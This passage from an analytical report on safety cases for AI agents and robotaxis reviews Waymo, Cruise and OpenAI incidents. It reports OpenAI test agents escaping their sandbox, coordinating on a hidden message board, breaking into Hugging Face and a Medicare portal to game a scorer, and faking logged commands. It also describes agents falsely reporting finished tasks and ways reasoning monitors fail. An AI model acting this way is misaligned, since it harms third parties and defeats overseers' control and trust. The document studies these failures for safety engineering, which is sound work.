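Cruise had plain evidence after the crash but was slow to share it. Some employees knew about the dragging and did not tell the colleagues who briefed regulators the next day, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud in these meetings and preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Fortune (2024) reported that a bad connection stopped the video from playing in some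 meetings. Cruise did describe the dragging in a later written report to the federal regulator, according to the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, according to Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report.

UL 4600's feedback loop runs mostly inside the company. Cruise's engineers had the recording from the start, so they could have corrected their own cars without telling anyone. Regulators and other companies can learn only from what a company chooses, or is legally required, to tell them.

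### Waymo's school buses, 2025

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, repeatedly failed to do so:

- 20 August: Waymo released the first version of the software it would later recall, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.
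- 22 September: a Waymo taxi in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing. A media report about it led the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The investigation opened on 17 October.
- 5 November: Waymo began installing new software and assured Austin's school district that updates had resolved the problem.
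- 24 November: by this date the district, Austin ISD, had reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance, and in one of them a student was still in the road.
- 10 December: Waymo notified the regulator of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.
- 12 and 14 January 2026: two more incidents occurred in Austin, according to NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

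The first fix came 44 days after the Atlanta incident and the recall came 79 days after it, but cars were still passing buses after 112 days.

Any reasonable list of scenarios would include a stopped school bus. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo, Topka (2025) noted that the district's letter cited both state and city law. Supporters of catalogues can fairly cite this case, because school-bus tests required for every release might have caught the fault before any child was at risk. The fault may predate the August release, though. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May.

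Feedback worked better here than in the Cruise case, since there were many warnings and no reported injuries. But the warnings came from outside the company, because cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the district reported them to the police. A car whose software classifies a pass as legal will not log it as a violation, so an indicator based on the cars' own classifications could have looked normal throughout.

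It was also hard to tell whether the fix had worked. Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that the district's count of violations had risen to 24 by mid-January. That is a lower rate than in the autumn, though schools were closed for part of the time. At 1.5 violations a week, there is only about a 5% chance of two school weeks without one, so two such weeks would be fair evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that would take about 20 school weeks without a violation. Waymo's August and November releases were 11 weeks apart, so data from one city could not have shown a drop that large before the software changed. Waymo can shorten the wait by pooling data from several cities and by running old recordings through the new software.

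### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. The agents in the test were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it.

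There were plenty of early signs. The technical report by OpenAI gives dates for them:

- 12 May: during a training run, an agent that could not find a file left a note asking for it in Artifactory, the service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents began leaving notes there too.
- 26 May: agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed both the message board and some disallowed internet access.
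- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- 5 July: heavy agent traffic had made Artifactory unavailable, and responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about, and let the tests resume on 7 July.
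- 8 July: agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

The internal team's observation came 46 days before the first breach of Hugging Face, and the June alert came 14 days before it. People saw the signs and investigated them but did not stop the activity. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

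The July repairs closed specific holes in Artifactory but left agents with the same reason to look for holes. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some tasks are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reviewer who treated the May notes as a defeater for the claim "these agents cannot communicate" might have asked why the agents wanted to communicate. OpenAI's September rules for training runs now require a pause when a new problem could invalidate the safety case.

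OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning could have helped, but it was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated that model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is easier to make in hindsight, but a day's warning would have been valuable. Once agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

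Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI staff connected the two incidents the next day, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

### The Medicare breach and the other cases

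Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the responsible agency, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*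 (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had made the breach public.

OpenAI's agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. Outside researchers documented this in early September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known for weeks and said it had not disclosed the incident because it resembled others it had already shared.

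| Incident | OpenAI identified it after | The affected organisation knew after | The public knew after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 days | 5 days at most | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare, 19 June | 54 days at most | 84 days | 97 days |
| German wiki, from mid-May | Unknown | Unknown | About 16 weeks |

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came from finding the incident, but 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of it and its email. During that time the portal's owner could not fix a hole that OpenAI knew about. The agency's slow handling of its inbox added little by comparison.

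In September OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 in all, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest four included two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months later. A case from May or June that first appeared between 17 September and 16 October was 11 to 24 weeks old when published.

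These figures cover only incidents that somebody found. An incident from May that was still undiscovered in December would already have a longer delay than any in the table. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have failed to report, or even to notice, much more severe incidents. Disclosure is also largely voluntary. The head of an AI watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these, although some of those laws require companies to report certain serious incidents.

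### How an indicator can fail

Monitoring can fail even when a company reads all of its agents' written reasoning and counts how often they mention taking shortcuts. If the company also trains the agents to keep that count low, the count can fall without their behaviour improving.

The agent might take 100 shortcuts a month and mention 90 of them in its written reasoning. If the training only teaches it not to mention shortcuts, it may still take 100 but mention just 40. The indicator then falls by more than half, while the number of shortcuts a reader of the reasoning would miss rises from 10 to 60. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning.

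An indicator can also weaken without anyone training against it. Fortune reported that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. A threshold of, say, five flagged actions per 10,000 jobs would then be too lenient for the new model, because five flags would correspond to more real misbehaviour. Each time the model changes, the company would have to remeasure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses, perhaps by planting known examples.

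Agents may also tamper with the records. Those in the Hugging Face attack developed a way to show one command in their logs while running another, and Wijk and colleagues at METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All of these fakes were small tests intended to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since the fakes were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Even on OpenAI's account, agents had a reason to falsify evidence and were getting better at it.

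Finally, someone has to analyse the data. The METR team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents analyse them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Outside testers have since found gaps in one laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

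### Is feedback easier to use for agents than for cars?

Field feedback should in some ways work well for AI agents, because a company can keep a log of every command an agent runs and search it later for a hazard that nobody had thought of at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach this way, and without the old logs it might never have learned that its agent had been inside the portal. Its account of the Hugging Face attack dates individual steps to the minute.

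Companies can also stop an agent faster than they can repair a fleet of cars. Waymo took 12 days to install its November software, while the owner of the invoice agent can revoke its password for the payment system in a minute. Large organisations may find it harder to stop an agent. OpenAI started blocking the test on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work with the models involved, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

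The third advantage is that most agents do a lot of work in which mistakes matter little. An agent that looks for a way around an access restriction while completing a spreadsheet may later do the same in a payment system. The note that an agent left in Artifactory on 12 May, 60 days before the attack, was a harmless warning of this kind. If agents usually misbehave in small ways first, they may produce more near misses per serious harm than cars do. Companies benefit only if they treat the small cases as signs of a larger problem, which OpenAI did not do in May or June.

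However, copies of an agent can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use the same agent to process 10,000 invoices a month, and an update makes it leak a file once per 10,000 invoices. The first leak will probably happen within an hour or so, and there will be about 33 a day. If the developer takes 54 days to notice, as OpenAI may have done with Medicare, there will be about 1,800 leaks. If an alert goes out within 30 minutes, as OpenAI now aims for, and the developer stops the agents at once, the expected number of leaks is less than one. Running many copies speeds up harm as well as data collection, so the delay matters more than it would for a single agent.

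Copies of an AI agent can also teach each other. When one driverless taxi passes a school bus, the others do not learn a new way to pass buses. But at OpenAI, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds then switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours, over 90% quickly joined in. Counting each copy as a separate trial, as the rule of three does, would badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

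Some of the harm is also irreversible. Restoring an earlier version of the software does not undo the leak of a supplier's bank details or the theft of a password. Waymo could learn from incidents in which its cars passed buses without hitting anyone, but when an agent handles confidential files, the first observable sign of a hazard may be the loss itself. Holding payments for a day gives feedback time to work, but a delay cannot help once a file has reached someone else's server.

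Frequent model changes also make the fourth condition difficult to meet. If the supplier replaces the invoice agent's model every three months, a fault that takes 54 days to find goes unnoticed for more than half the time that model is in use. Data from a company's own tests may also not apply to what customers use. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that small changes in the set-up can make old measurements overstate or understate the risk.

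The damage can outlast the model that caused it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A company that retires a faulty model therefore has to check what the model left behind, or the next one may start with access that no safety case covered.

A developer can limit the harm from late feedback by releasing each new version to a few users first. If ten of the 1,000 companies use the new invoice agent for two weeks, it will process about 50,000 invoices and should cause about five leaks, with a better than 99% chance of at least one. The trial helps only if somebody checks the outgoing network traffic before the other 990 companies get the new version. It could also miss hazards that need many copies at once, such as a message board that becomes useful only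 when hundreds of agents are writing on it.

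## The evidence a safety argument for an agent would need

A limited first release protects the other 990 companies only if the developer decides beforehand what to measure and which results would stop the wider release. A safety case is a natural place to record those decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* contains probably the fullest published attempt at a safety case for an agent, which concerns a fictional company called RobotCorp.

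### The RobotCorp case

Six researchers, one of whom had led the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, spent 12 weeks on the exercise. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, for instance in car factories. Its chief executive wants an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Code written in those months may stay in a robot for years, so the claim covers harm at any time in the robot's life.

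The team first planned to let the whole company use Gemini and to rely on DeepMind's argument that the model could not scheme successfully. They found objections to that argument that they could not answer, so they restricted the agent to the product developers and enlarged the system they were assessing. That system now includes the model as RobotCorp has set it up, the agent's permissions, the checks on its code, monitoring of the company's other systems, and safeguards in the robots. The model as Google supplies it, the internet and the rest of RobotCorp count as surroundings. Enlarging the system made a safety argument look feasible, because a fault in the code can then hurt someone only if the checks miss it and the robot's physical safeguards also fail.

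Nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the team lists this as a defeater. If 1,000 companies each made the same claim and renewed it every three months, they could together cause an unacceptable harm every two and a half years, and somebody would have to argue that this was tolerable. Experience could not confirm the figure either, because by the rule of three that would take about 30,000 three-month periods without such a harm.

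The team divided the allowed risk by cause: 1 in 20,000 for harm from malicious people, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming by the agent. It worked out only the scheming part and left the others to separate safety cases outside the project, so three-quarters of the allowed risk still has no supporting argument. It assigned the whole scheming allowance to faulty robot code, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks RobotCorp's finances or contracts directly, though the team says it has not settled these allocations.

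Under RobotCorp's update rule, which is stricter than most, any change to the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions removes the agent's right to add code to the product. The agent can only propose changes until the company has repeated its checks. All the evidence therefore applies only to a named configuration. Suspending the agent does not fix code already in customers' robots, so the team added an audit of shipped software, with a recall if the software fails it, and recorded the risk that remained.

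### Eighteen defeaters and a smaller decision

The team lists 18 defeaters. It counts one as superseded and leaves the other 17 at least partly unresolved. Eleven of the 18 attack the argument that the model is unable to scheme, which the team expects to delete. That would leave six:

- The agent may act faster than anyone can respond.
- The safeguards may share a weakness, so that one failure defeats them all.
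- One of the controls is so new that nobody knows how well it should work.
- The 1 in 10,000 target has no derivation.
- Employees may change how they work as they get used to the agent.
- Teams that are not supposed to use the agent may do so undetected.

The superseded defeater concerned an assumption from DeepMind's case that oversight which works on employees will also work on an AI. The team dropped this assumption because no measurement could have shown it to be false. They replaced it with the claim that the checks catch at least a stated share of the harmful changes made by an adversary of stated skill. This is a clear improvement because RobotCorp could test the claim by planting harmful changes and counting how many get through, but the team has not yet given the share a value.

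All 11 items of evidence for the new controls are marked "to be gathered". The team could not argue that the agent was safe to use, so it changed the decision that the safety case had to support. RobotCorp's head of product development would first decide whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence, and would decide about deployment later. Mistakes about funding are much easier to reverse than mistakes about robots, and an incomplete safety case can support a funding decision because it only has to show that a sound case is achievable. The team admits that it did not compare the cost of this work with the time the agent would save, which the head of product development would certainly want to know.

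### Safety cases for components

RobotCorp had hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case, much as a carmaker relies on a brake supplier's documents, but could not for three reasons. DeepMind's claim covered only use inside Google, where Google's own oversight applied, and "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The reviewers had taken severe harm to mean harm above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The case also still had unresolved defeaters.

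The team therefore wants model developers to supply component safety cases, which are arguments about the model that customers can include in their own safety cases. Suppliers of railway equipment and car parts already state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer has to do. The team asks model developers to state such conditions too, along with how and how often the model fails, and to provide capability test results for a named version. The owner of the invoice agent could use a statement that the model obeys no more than a certain share of planted instructions if the software labels incoming mail as untrusted, and a promise of 30 days' notice before the model changes.

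The team says frontier developers do not currently provide such cases. It also expects that arguments that a model is unable to cause harm will stop working for the most capable models, and cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of this. An argument that a model is aligned, and so safe in any setting, would serve customers just as well, but the team knows of none. Developers could fairly object that publishing a list of failure modes would help attackers, but they could still give the list to customers and assessors in confidence.

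### An illustrative argument for the invoice agent

The invoice agent needs a smaller argument than RobotCorp's. The one below is an illustration, and all its figures are assumptions. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a month. The payment system pays only approved accounts, caps each payment at $5,000 and holds the money for a day. The top claim might read:

- Scope: the agent, in its recorded configuration, handles up to 30,000 invoices from approved suppliers without a person approving each payment.
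- Duration: three months from release.
- Harm threshold: the company permanently loses more than $50,000, or the bank details of more than ten suppliers reach someone who should not have them.
- Claim: the chance of such harm is below 1 in 100.

Unlike RobotCorp's figure, the 1 in 100 has a derivation. Suppose the finance department's clerks have caused one such harm in the past 25 years, which is 100 three-month periods, and the company wants the agent to do no worse. One event is very weak evidence, but a reviewer can see where the number came from and challenge it.

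Five smaller claims support the top one. The table gives each with its main evidence, a likely defeater and a safety performance indicator (SPI).

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it | SPI and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions: the agent cannot pay unapproved accounts, exceed the cap or contact unlisted servers | System settings, a formal check of the rules, logs of attacks on the controls | A stored password or a shell command that gets around a limit | Completed actions outside the limits: one |
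| Behaviour: the agent violates a written rule in at most 1 task in 10,000 | Replays of old invoices, catalogue tests, attacks by people who adapt | The agent recognises tests, or the mail changes | Violations in a block of 5,000 tasks: three |
| Detection and recovery: a separate check catches 95% of violations before money leaves | Planted violations and practice recalls | Real violations are harder to spot than planted ones | Misses among 20 planted violations a month: four |
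| Change: within an hour of any change to the configuration, the agent loses the power to release payments | Version records, results of repeated tests | The supplier changes the model without saying so | Payments released more than an hour after an unchecked change: one |
| Unknowns: at most 1 task in 1,000 brings a new kind of surprise, and outside limits contain the harm | Counts over successive batches, independent attempts to break the system, tests of the limits | Staff sort surprises too broadly, or a harm falls outside the limits | New kinds in a batch of 2,000 tasks: six |

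We can check the top claim by multiplying the rates in the behaviour and detection claims. Over 30,000 tasks the company should expect three violations. If the separate check misses one in 20, and one in 20 of those misses costs more than $50,000, the expected number of serious losses is 3 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 0.0075. That is three-quarters of the allowed 1 in 100, which leaves a quarter for leaks of bank details. The second 1 in 20 is the weakest assumption, because a fraudster after a large sum would also try to avoid detection. The calculation is therefore reasonable for the agent's own mistakes but probably underestimates serious losses from attacks.

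### Permitted actions and behaviour within them

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to get evidence for the first claim. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with it, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and it uses only tools it is allowed to use.

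To prevent this, the developers start from the people the agent affects and ask what each could lose, which behaviour would cause the loss, and what rule would stop it. Software outside the agent then enforces the rules by blocking, requiring or allowing a step, or by asking a person. In this case it would block private details from reaching anyone who was not invited to the appointment. The researchers modelled a simplified version of the agent and its tools in Alloy, a language for checking designs, and used it to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

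The same method would suit the invoice agent, with a rule that bank details may go only to the payment system and to the supplier they belong to. But the proof would cover a model of the system, which might differ from the real one, and it would depend on something labelling the bank details correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce such rules on a real agent. They chose a narrow agent because they think nobody can write precise enough requirements for a general assistant. A shell causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale, so the company should remove it or run it on a machine with no network connection.

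Blocking individually unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes a task safely, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). For example, the payment system might refuse a payment, and the agent might then email the supplier to say that the money is on its way. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar false report, in which an agent completes only the first and last steps of a five-step task but reports that it did all five. Testers therefore have to judge the whole task, including any emails the agent sends, against records the agent did not write.

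A safety argument also needs evidence of how bad the agent's failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes 12 measures of whether an agent behaves consistently, handles faults and rewording, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and fails without doing much harm. Across the 15 models tested, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may have done better, but a company still shouldn't infer reliability from capability.

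Rabanser and colleagues' safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how much harm the violations do, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that breaks minor rules in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as one that breaks the most serious rules in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averages hide rare disasters, but the safety score can hide them too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern in which most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes this more worrying. The invoice agent's owner should therefore count only serious violations in the behaviour SPI and track misformatted dates separately.

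A safe test result is also weak evidence if the agent never encountered the hazard. *AgentS4D* (2026), a catalogue of 328 cases, distinguishes safe runs in which the agent demonstrably encountered the hazard from other safe runs. For example, an agent that never opens an attachment containing a planted instruction passes without being tested on that instruction. *AgentS4D* also runs each case on 20 combinations of model and surrounding software, which is sensible because the company's claim is about one such combination.

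### Detection, recovery and change

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a single threshold on a warning signal can work well, but that "the monitor is only as good as its signal". The company can get a better signal than the agent's reasoning by having a separate program compare each day's payments with purchase orders and bank records while the money is still on hold.

The company can test this check by planting violations. If the check catches 59 in a row, that supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. After release, the company plants 20 more each month. At a 95% detection rate, it should expect one miss a month, and four or more would occur by chance in about 1.6% of months. Staff should also practise recalling payments, because detecting a violation doesn't help if nobody available knows how to stop the payment.

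Changes are harder to detect because, as Lee and colleagues warn, another company may update the model without notice. The owner could run the same 200 old invoices every night and look for a sudden difference in the results. At 50 cents each, that costs $100 a night. Dykstra proposes measuring invalidation latency, which here could be the time between a change that undermines a claim and the moment the company stops relying on it. At about 14 invoices an hour, a delay of an hour exposes few payments, but a delay of a month exposes 10,000.

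After a change, the company has to decide how much evidence to rebuild. Under RobotCorp's rule, the agent would prepare payments for a clerk to approve until the company had enough evidence that the new model was reliable. If that took 30,000 real invoices, an agent whose model changes every quarter would never run unattended. Replays are much faster, though they resemble real work less closely. To retest the limits on payments, the company needs only to run a new round of attacks.

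### Evidence about unknowns

No test can target a hazard that nobody has thought of, but three kinds of evidence bear on the last claim.

First, the company can count new kinds of surprise during a supervised trial, where a surprise is anything the hazard list does not cover, whether or not it did harm. Suppose the company runs five batches of 2,000 tasks and finds 15, 7, 3, 1 and 1 new kinds. The last two batches fit the claim of at most 1 new kind per 1,000 tasks, but confirming it would take about 3,000 tasks in a row with no new kind. An agent with counts of 15, 10, 8, 7 and 7 might have the same score on a fixed catalogue, but the company should expect about 35 new kinds a month from it and should not let it work alone.

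After 3,000 coding sessions, Li and colleagues were still finding new kinds of failure in nearly 10% of cases. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore looks far out of reach for coding agents. The invoice agent may do much better because invoices vary less than code, but only a trial would show whether it does.

Sorting surprises also takes staff time. Li and colleagues had a language model do much of the labelling while experts checked a sample. In their experiment, this cut the number of expert labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. At 50 cents a task, the invoice company would spend about $2,950 more on runs. It would save about 180 hours of labour if each label takes five minutes, so the extra spending is probably worthwhile.

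A language model can also search replayed work for misbehaviour that nobody has named. Williams and colleagues report that such a search would have found one new fault in a ChatGPT model before release: the model misused the browser as a calculator. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which they found in hindsight.

Second, outsiders can try to break the system. Two people working for ten days would cost $24,000 at the rate assumed earlier. They should have the agent's instructions, the network plan and permission to keep trying after a failure. Their result shows only whether a certain amount of skilled effort broke the system, not a probability, so the safety case should record the effort as well as the outcome.

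Testers can extrapolate to some extent for behaviours they can name. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each of many queries was to produce a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, which let them forecast for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The company could use this method to estimate how often its agent will approve a forged invoice over a year. It could not have forecast the upload to a free file converter unless somebody had already thought to test for uploads.

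Third, some limits hold whatever the agent does. Bellay and colleagues recommend treating an agent as safety engineers treat people, by assuming that it will make mistakes and designing the surrounding system to contain them. The invoice agent pays about $200,000 on an ordinary working day if the average invoice is $400, so a ceiling on total daily payments low enough to prevent a $50,000 loss would also stop the work. A ceiling of $10,000 a day for each supplier is more practical. A fraudster who controlled one approved account would then need six days to take more than $50,000, so the daily comparison would have several chances to detect the fraud. A fault that affects every supplier at once could still cost more than $50,000 in a day, and the company would then depend on the one-day hold.

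Data is harder to protect because nobody can recall it once it has been sent. The company could hide bank details from the agent and let the payment system look them up. But suppliers print their details on invoices, and software that blanks them out would probably fail on the same unreadable attachment that led the agent to look for a converter. The list of permitted servers would still stop the agent from uploading the attachment.

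### Three violations in 5,000 tasks

Suppose the agent has been running unattended for two weeks and has completed 5,000 tasks. The company has found three serious violations. The behaviour claim allows 1 in 10,000, so the expected number was 0.5. If violations occur independently, the chances for an agent exactly at the limit are:

| Violations in 5,000 tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
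| One | 30.3% |
| Two | 7.6% |
| Three or more | 1.4% |

The company should therefore suspend the claim. The 1.4% is the chance of a result this bad from an agent that only just meets the claim, not the chance that the claim is true. If the observed rate of 6 in 10,000 continued, the company could expect 18 violations in three months instead of three, and the expected number of serious losses would rise from 0.0075 to 0.045. The top claim fails as well.

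The response might go as follows:

1. The payment system immediately stops accepting releases from the agent. The agent goes on preparing payments, and clerks approve them.
2. Staff recall any doubtful payments still on hold and search all 5,000 tasks for similar violations that the checks missed.
3. Engineers find the causes. Suppose that in two cases the agent paid a credit note (a document that reduces what the company owes) as if it were an invoice, and in the third it paid twice after the payment system timed out.
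4. The company repairs the system. The payment system can reject a second payment for the same invoice number, and the agent can hand all credit notes to a clerk.
5. The company repairs the safety case. It removes credit notes from the operational design domain, adds both faults to the hazard list and the test suite, and asks why the trial missed them.
6. An independent reviewer decides whether the agent may release payments again.

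Handing credit notes to clerks adds little work. If they make up 3% of the work, clerks get 300 a month, which take about 25 hours at five minutes each. It also leaves the company less to prove than retraining the agent would. The company no longer has to show that the agent understands credit notes, only that it recognises them, preferably with a separate program that checks for them first.

The reviewer should not simply wait for a fortnight without violations. An agent with a true rate of 6 in 10,000 would complete 5,000 tasks without a violation about 5% of the time, and the company would be tempted to restart after whichever fortnight happened to be clean. The new configuration needs its own replays, and the company could then restart with a lower payment cap. It should also have written down in advance what counts as a serious violation. Otherwise someone could decide afterwards that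 one of the three violations was not serious, leaving too few to trip the indicator.

The threshold can lead to both false alarms and missed detections. An agent exactly at the limit has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm over three months, or six blocks of 5,000 tasks. An agent five times worse than the limit trips the indicator in only 46% of blocks, although it has an 84% chance of doing so within six weeks. Lowering the threshold to two violations per block would detect that agent sooner, but an agent at the limit would then trigger a false alarm in about 9% of blocks. The company can accept slow detection here only because the payment limits and the daily comparison contain the damage in the meantime.

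### What a catalogue can supply

A scenario catalogue could provide some of this evidence ready-made. Most of the rest depends on the company's own systems and mail, and some cannot be obtained at all.

| Evidence | Can a catalogue supply it? | Can the company get it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Results on known attacks and mistakes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat tests after a model change | Yes | Yes, if the company notices the change |
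| Planted violations for the separate check | Partly, as a standard set | Yes |
| Attacks on payment and network limits | Partly, since each installation differs | Yes |
| Formal check of the data rules | No | Yes, for a simplified model of the system |
| Behaviour on the company's own invoices | No | Yes, through replays and a supervised trial |
| Rate of new kinds of surprise | No | Yes, but without their severity |
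| Component safety case for the model | No | No |
| Proof that the agent behaves the same when it does not suspect a test | No | No |
| Success rate of future attackers | No | No |
| Upper limit on harm from failures too rare to sample | No | Only where outside limits contain the harm |

Model developers could supply the first of the missing items fairly soon if large customers or regulators insisted. The problem of models recognising tests needs research. Nobody can measure what future attackers will do, because they will adapt to whatever defences the company has.

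The company can also narrow what the agent decides, as RobotCorp did. It could let the agent release payments of up to $500 to suppliers it has paid before, while clerks approve everything else. The company would then lose more than $50,000 only if the daily comparison missed over 100 wrong payments.
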